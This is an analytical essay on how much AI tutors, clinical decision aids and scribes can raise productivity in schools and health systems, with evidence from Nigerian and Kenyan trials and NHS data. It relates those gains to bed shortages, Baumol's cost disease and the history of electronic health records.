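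In both trials, only the pupils who used AI got extra teaching or practice. De Simone and colleagues argue that extra teaching time alone cannot explain the gain in Nigeria, because extra teaching in groups of about 30 usually has little effect. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it with a third group that had the same sessions without a chatbot. The paper also cites an after-school programme in India that used older, non-generative software and raised maths scores by 0.37 SD in four and a half months. Pupils may therefore benefit mainly from practice at the right level, which does not always need a chatbot.

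American pupils gained far less in the Khanmigo trial. The small size of the African trials probably explains some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the Khanmigo pupils were compared with pupils in other remedial lessons, while the African pupils were compared with pupils who had no extra lessons. The African pupils also probably gained more because they used the tools more. Pupils in Nigeria attended 72% of sessions on average, whereas many American pupils never opened the AI tutors they were given.

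These gains took little of a teacher's time. A Nigerian teacher supervised about 30 pupils, so each pupil's 18 hours took about 36 minutes of teacher time, not counting three days' training. The chatbot could partly make up for a teacher's weak subject knowledge because the teacher did not have to explain the English, but someone still had to stay after school to supervise.

Scarcity did not always make AI more useful. In the Nigerian trial, pupils who already had higher marks and those from better-off families gained more. Some of the poorest pupils had little or no experience with computers before the sessions.

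### What software cannot supply

A correct warning helps a patient only if the patient can get the care that should follow. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, who heard an infant's heart murmur after AI Consult prompted her to check. She said it was "something I would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started the child on medicine. The same warning would have been much less useful in a district with no specialist within reach.

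Even in Nairobi, many patients did not go on to get tests or treatment. In the randomised trial, clinicians identified about half of the adults they checked as at risk of diabetes, but tested only 5% to 6% of those patients. Of those newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment in the group with AI and 24% in the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial does not show why so few were tested or treated, but the on-screen advice did not solve the problem.

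Penda is also better equipped than many African clinics. It has used electronic records since 2017 and regularly checks the quality of its care. AI Consult needs electronic records, so a clinic that keeps its records on paper could not use it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that a less well-run clinic might gain more from the tool because it has more to improve, but it would also find the tool harder to use.

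Schools face similar limits. The Nigerian programme chose schools that already had computer labs, but pupils shared the machines in pairs, and power cuts and internet failures were common. Rori avoids some of these problems because it works on basic phones over a slow connection. According to Henkel and colleagues, about 90% of West Africans own a mobile phone, while fewer than 20% have a computer and good internet at home. A school still needs enough phones for a class, a way to charge them and money for data.

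### Who pays when donors leave

The AI itself costs very little. In the Nairobi trial, the model cost $0.04 per patient. Patients in the AI group spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics than those in the group without AI, who spent an average of $3.85. That saving more than covered the cost of the model, though not the record system or the staff who maintain it. Penda's clinics average about 25,000 visits a year, so the model would cost each clinic about $1,000 a year.

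The Horizon 1000 programme works out at $50,000 per clinic, some of it in technology and technical support, which leaves most of it for training, equipment and connections. Mateen, who is chief AI officer at the health non-profit PATH and also worked on the Nairobi trial, argues in *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails* that African health AI depends as much on "boring infrastructure" as on money for new ideas.

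If donors left, a health ministry could probably keep paying for the model, but replacing their money for staff, tests and medicines would be much harder. Horizon 1000 began about a year after the United States shut down its aid agency, USAID (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

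## Which limits would remain if the tools worked well?

If every tool matched its best measured result, emergency doctors would see 13% more patients per shift, radiologists would do 44% fewer readings of screening mammograms, and primary teachers would save 49 minutes a week on planning. English hospitals would still run out of beds, and schools would still need an adult in every room. Care and teaching would also keep getting more expensive relative to most other things, because a tool that saves time once does not stop wages from rising.

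### One patient, from referral to discharge

Early on, AI could help the retired woman who needs a new knee. Her GP's software drafts the referral, and the surgeon may see her a little sooner because clinic notes take less time. But if she needs an MRI scan, she joins another queue. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, reported in the May edition of its *Activity Tracker* (2026) that a record 1.92 million were waiting for diagnostic tests. Software can read her scan within minutes, but a radiographer and a scanner have to be free to take it first.

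For the operation she needs a surgeon, an anaesthetist, a theatre and a bed on the same day. None of the tools in the trials shortens surgery, so a theatre that can do four knee replacements a day can still do only four. The bed is the least certain of these. NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) reports that in the first week of March 2026, 95.2% of adult general and acute beds were full, and patients who no longer needed to be in hospital filled 13,967 beds a day. If emergency patients take the last free beds on the morning of her operation, the hospital sends the woman home and the theatre team loses the slot.

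Over the past four years, patients who were well enough to leave have taken up about 10% of all hospital beds, according to The King's Fund's *Waiting to get in, waiting to get out*. At that rate, a 500-bed hospital with 475 beds full would have 50 occupied by these patients and 425 by patients who still needed hospital care. If those 50 patients could leave on the day they were ready, the hospital could treat up to 12% more patients in the same 475 beds (475 ÷ 425), provided it had the theatres and staff. An AI scribe that halved the time doctors spent on notes would not increase admissions while the beds stayed full.

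The woman lives alone and can't yet wash or dress herself after the operation. Software can write her discharge letter and predict on the day she arrives that she will need a carer, but somebody still has to visit her at home. The King's Fund puts the cost of delayed discharges at £2.7 billion in 2025/26, or about £570 per bed per day. Hospitals bear that cost, but local councils pay for much of social care, so a council that funded more home visits would be spending its own money to relieve the hospital's budget.

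AI may shorten delays that start inside the hospital, such as those caused by late paperwork or medicines, but earlier software has a mixed record here. In *From diagnosis to delivery*, the first report of the Health Foundation's NHS Productivity Commission, Allas, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) note that 70% of the regional partnerships that plan NHS care have electronic systems for managing beds, but fewer than 40% report benefits.

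The shortage of beds also affects emergency departments, which produced the best British result for scribes. Church (2026), in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*, reports that more than 170,000 people in England waited over 12 hours in October 2026 before they went home, got a bed or moved elsewhere. Faster doctors would help patients who can go straight home. Patients who need admission would learn this sooner but would still wait on a trolley until a bed was free.

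English hospitals offer an example of what happens when the number of doctors grows faster than the number of beds. Allas and colleagues report that the UK had about 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people in 2019, compared with 7.9 in Germany, and that the real value of NHS buildings and equipment per worker has fallen by 36% since 2010. The hospital workforce grew, but admissions per hospital doctor were 18.1% lower in 2024/25 than in 2018/19. GP appointments need little more than a consulting room, and the number per GP fell by only 2.3% over the same period.

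The Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued in *NHS productivity puzzle* (2023) that staff lose time working around missing beds and equipment, and that extra staff could cut the backlog only if hospitals had more capacity. Bed shortages don't fully explain the fall in productivity since the pandemic. An internal NHS review, described in Healthcare Management's *Delayed discharge up 15% on pre-Covid levels*, called delayed discharge a major contributor but attributed about a third of the fall to strikes.

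### The school day

Even a perfect AI tutor would need time in the school day. An English school teaches for about 950 hours a year (190 days of five hours). The Nigerian programme offered 18 hours per pupil, which most schools could fit in. Half an hour of tutoring every day would take 95 hours, a tenth of the timetable. That time would have to come from another subject unless the school lengthened its day and paid staff to stay.

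Schools also look after children while their parents work, so a class of ten-year-olds needs an adult in the room even if software does all the teaching. In England, the law generally limits classes of five- to seven-year-olds to 30 pupils per teacher. Older pupils have no such limit, and one adult might manage to watch sixty of them practising on laptops. But few schools have a room for sixty apart from the hall. Combining two classrooms requires capital spending, which governments often cut first. The Institute for Government found that capital spending fell by almost a third between 2009/10 and 2012/13.

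Special needs provision has a bottleneck much like the hospital's. More than 600,000 children and young people in England have an education, health and care plan, a legal document that sets out the support their council must arrange. Software could draft a plan in minutes, but the council still has to get advice from an educational psychologist, and the plan may call for a place in a special school. If an area has 100 such places and 120 children who need one, faster drafting still leaves 20 children without a place, though their families find out sooner. Speech recognition and text-to-speech may let some pupils manage in an ordinary class with less help, which would reduce the number who need a special school.

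### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why services such as nursing, teaching and live music keep getting more expensive even when the people providing them work as well as ever. His model has two sectors, one where output per hour keeps growing and one where it does not.

Suppose a furniture factory and a clinic both pay £20 an hour. A factory worker makes ten chairs an hour, so each chair costs £2 in wages. A nurse sees two patients an hour, so each patient costs £10. Better machines raise the factory's output per worker by 2% a year, and its wages rise by 2% too, so the wage cost of a chair stays at £2. The clinic has to match those wages or its nurses will leave. After 20 years the hourly wage is £29.72 and the nurse still sees two patients an hour, so each patient costs £14.86. The wage cost of an appointment has risen from that of five chairs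 to that of 7.4.

If wages grow at a rate *g* each year and the clinic's productivity at a rate *h*, the relative cost of care after *t* years is its starting level multiplied by ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*))^*t*. The table shows this cost for care that costs £100 today, with wages growing by 2% a year.

| Productivity of care | Cost after 10 years | Cost after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | £122 | £149 |
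| One gain of 5% in the first year | £116 | £142 |
| Growth of 0.5% a year | £116 | £134 |
| Growth of 1.4% a year | £106 | £113 |

A single 5% gain offsets about two and a half years of wage growth. After ten years, it has raised output by as much as growth of 0.5% a year would have, but after twenty, by much less. The 13% rise at St George's, the best British result for a scribe, would offset just over six years of wage growth if every service could match it. Even if software wrote all the notes for a doctor who spends 30% of her time on them, and she gave all the saved time to patients, the result would be a one-time 43% rise in output. That would offset 18 years of wage growth, after which the cost would start rising again.

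The 1.4% in the last row is roughly what the Health Foundation's panel of experts thought a highly "tech-enabled" NHS could achieve over five years, given adequate funding and sustained investment. They expected about half that on the current course.

The model exaggerates the rise because wages are only part of the cost of care. If they are half of it and other costs rise no faster than prices generally, £100 of care costs £124 after 20 years instead of £149. The country can still afford care despite the disease, because the factory's growth makes it rich enough to buy the same care and more chairs. But people pay for most care and schooling through taxes or insurance, so taxes and premiums have to take a growing share of income, which governments find hard to defend.

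To hold the relative cost steady, software would have to take over about 2% of the clinician's remaining work per patient every year, after subtracting the time spent checking the software's work. After 20 years, each patient would take a third less of a clinician's time than today. A scribe cannot do this because it has nothing more to take over once it writes all the notes. A system might do it by moving on from notes to test results, then to prescription renewals and routine follow-up, if each version needed less checking than the last. Regulators would have to allow each step, as Utah is doing with prescriptions.

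Growth in capacity would slow again once most of the remaining work was physical. Suppose 40% of a nurse's time goes on washing patients, dressing wounds and other work that software cannot do. If everything else took no time, she could care for at most two and a half times as many patients. Raising that limit would take robots or a different way of caring for people.

### Who takes the freed hour

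Suppose AI frees an hour a week for a hospital doctor. The treasury could cut the budget on the assumption that she will do the same work in less time. Her employer could add patients to her clinic. She could go home earlier, or her patients could get longer appointments. The outcome depends largely on rules that were in place before the software.

Funding would remain a limit, because the government's plans for the NHS in England already assume 2% productivity growth a year. Allas and colleagues report that if growth is 1%, the service will need about £9 billion extra each year until the end of this parliament to provide the same care. Time saved by AI will therefore go first towards reaching the planned 2%.

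Treating extra patients also costs money, since a surgeon with a free hour still needs implants, drugs and a theatre team. In *Is the era of annual NHS top-ups over?*, an analysis for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Warner notes that the NHS broadly kept to its budget in 2025–26 for the first time in over a decade, partly because hospital activity grew more slowly. A trust under budget pressure may prefer to use the free hour to cut overtime. An American clinic that charges per visit has the opposite incentive and will try to fill the hour with more visits.

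Staffing ratios can stop an employer from using saved time to assign each nurse more patients. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards. If software saved each nurse an hour of record-keeping per shift, a ward of 30 patients would still need six nurses, so the saved time would go to the patients or the nurses. The ratio protects patients if a manager overestimates the software, but it also prevents a gain in output if the software works as well as the manager thinks. The national contract for teachers in England has a similar effect. It sets aside at least 10% of their teaching time for planning and marking, so a teacher who plans faster keeps the time she saves.

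Licensing rules determine whether a profession can hand off a task entirely. Where the rules let a nurse or the software act alone, the hospital can free the doctor for other work. Professional bodies often advise on these rules. They have good safety reasons for caution, but their members also have jobs and incomes to protect.

An employer may gain more time for patient care if it lets clinicians keep some of the time a tool saves. Allas and colleagues argue that services adopt technology faster when they keep some of the money or time it saves. Suppose an AI scribe could save a department 100 hours a month if clinicians used it for every patient. If managers fill all the saved time with appointments, clinicians might use the scribe for only 30% of patients, which would free 30 hours for extra care. If clinicians keep a quarter of the saved time and use the scribe for 60% of patients, it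 would save 60 hours, of which 45 would go to patients.

NHS England has not settled how to manage ownership of the benefits from technology. Its board has discussed changing its approach, according to HTN's *NHS England board updates on productivity league tables reporting and digital funding* (2026). Any hours the tools save are also needed to meet several government promises. The Institute for Government judges in *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) that competing demands make the government unlikely to achieve any of its goals for the NHS.

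### The precedent of electronic health records

Electronic health records raised similar hopes. In 2005 Richard Hillestad and colleagues at the research institute RAND estimated that the records could eventually save the United States about $81 billion a year, mostly through shorter hospital stays, less paperwork for nurses and more careful use of drugs and tests. Companies that sold such systems helped fund the research. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office objected that RAND had estimated what the records could save if health care changed to suit them, and had used only studies that found benefits.

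Congress approved incentives worth about $30 billion in 2009. The share of American hospitals with at least a basic electronic records system rose from about 9% in 2008 to about three-quarters in 2014. In a 2013 reappraisal, two other RAND researchers, Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones, reported that annual health spending had grown by about $800 billion since the forecast and that the promised savings had not appeared. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange records, and clinics and hospitals that had not reorganised their work around them.

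Spending would have risen without electronic records, so the increase alone doesn't show that they saved nothing. Studies of staff time give more direct evidence, but their findings are mixed. The Health Foundation's *Which technologies offer the biggest opportunities to save time in the NHS?* (2024) sampled 72 studies of electronic records and related tools, and 56% found that staff saved time while 44% found that they did not.

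In the same review, 85% of the 34 studies of software that automatically screens or interprets tests, X-rays and other records found that it saved time. The Health Foundation warns that there are fewer studies of newer technologies and that researchers are more likely to publish good results, so the figure for AI may fall as evidence accumulates. Part of the time that AI scribes save only makes up for time lost to electronic records, which added to the typing that scribes now reduce.

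### The case for patience

Kellermann and Jones still thought the records could deliver the savings. Like many optimists about AI, they expected the benefits to follow once organisations redesigned their work. The economic historian Paul David made the classic version of this argument in 1990. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Productivity surged only in the 1920s, after they put separate motors on their machines and laid out factories to suit the flow of work.

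Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later called this pattern the "productivity J-curve". Firms spend money and staff time on reorganising first, so measured productivity can dip before it rises.

If AI helps only after organisations change how they work, disappointing results from the first years of AI scribes or tutors are weak evidence about the long run. But a tool that will never help can produce the same early results. To distinguish the two cases, researchers can compare organisations that changed their appointments, roles and pathways with similar ones that only bought the software. If the first group is not doing better after several years, delay is no longer a good explanation for the poor results.

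The NHS has raised output before by redesigning work. The average hospital stay fell from 8.4 days in 2000/01 to 4.5 days in 2018/19, as surgeons adopted less invasive methods, safer anaesthetics let more patients go home the same day, and care outside hospital supported them at home. Allas and colleagues estimate that if stays had remained at 8.4 days, hospitals could have admitted a quarter fewer patients in 2018/19, and the NHS would have lost half of its productivity gain up to that year.

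That change drew on all four drivers in the NHS Productivity Commission's framework: workforce, capital, technology and innovation, and transformation (leadership, incentives and rules). Surgeons and nurses learned new methods, hospitals needed suitable equipment, techniques improved, and national payment rules rewarded shorter stays. A hospital that only buys an AI tool changes one of the four.

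Smaller projects followed the same pattern. In Sheffield, senior palliative care staff used mobile technology to advise junior colleagues during home visits. Fewer visits then needed two people, emergency admissions fell and patients reported better care, although this was a pilot. From 2015, five English trusts worked with the Virginia Mason Institute in Seattle on continuous improvement. Evaluators reported that the programme freed clinical time and helped patients move through the chosen services more smoothly. They also reported that the gains lasted best where boards kept to a few priorities and protected staff time for the work.

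Redesign is hard to pay for under annual budgets. Suppose a hospital spends £300,000 this year on retraining staff and changing its clinics, and from the third year saves £150,000 a year on agency doctors. It breaks even at the end of the fourth year, but a manager who has to balance the books by next March cannot wait that long. TRFT Library & Knowledge Service's *Breaking the cycle* (2026) summarises the Commission's final report. The ten recommendations it lists include a stable five-year framework for planning and investment, and a plan for the managers and other non-clinical staff who would have to run such changes.

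NHS England has begun to collect data that could help test the optimists' argument. It was due to start publishing each trust's monthly productivity growth in February 2026, with information on how digital adoption contributes, according to Digital Health's *NHS productivity data to track trusts’ digital and tech adoption*. NHS England already cites a 2.5% to 3% improvement in waiting lists at trusts that connected to all the core services of the NHS App. Better-run trusts may have connected first, so it will be more useful to compare each trust's productivity growth before and after it changed how it works.
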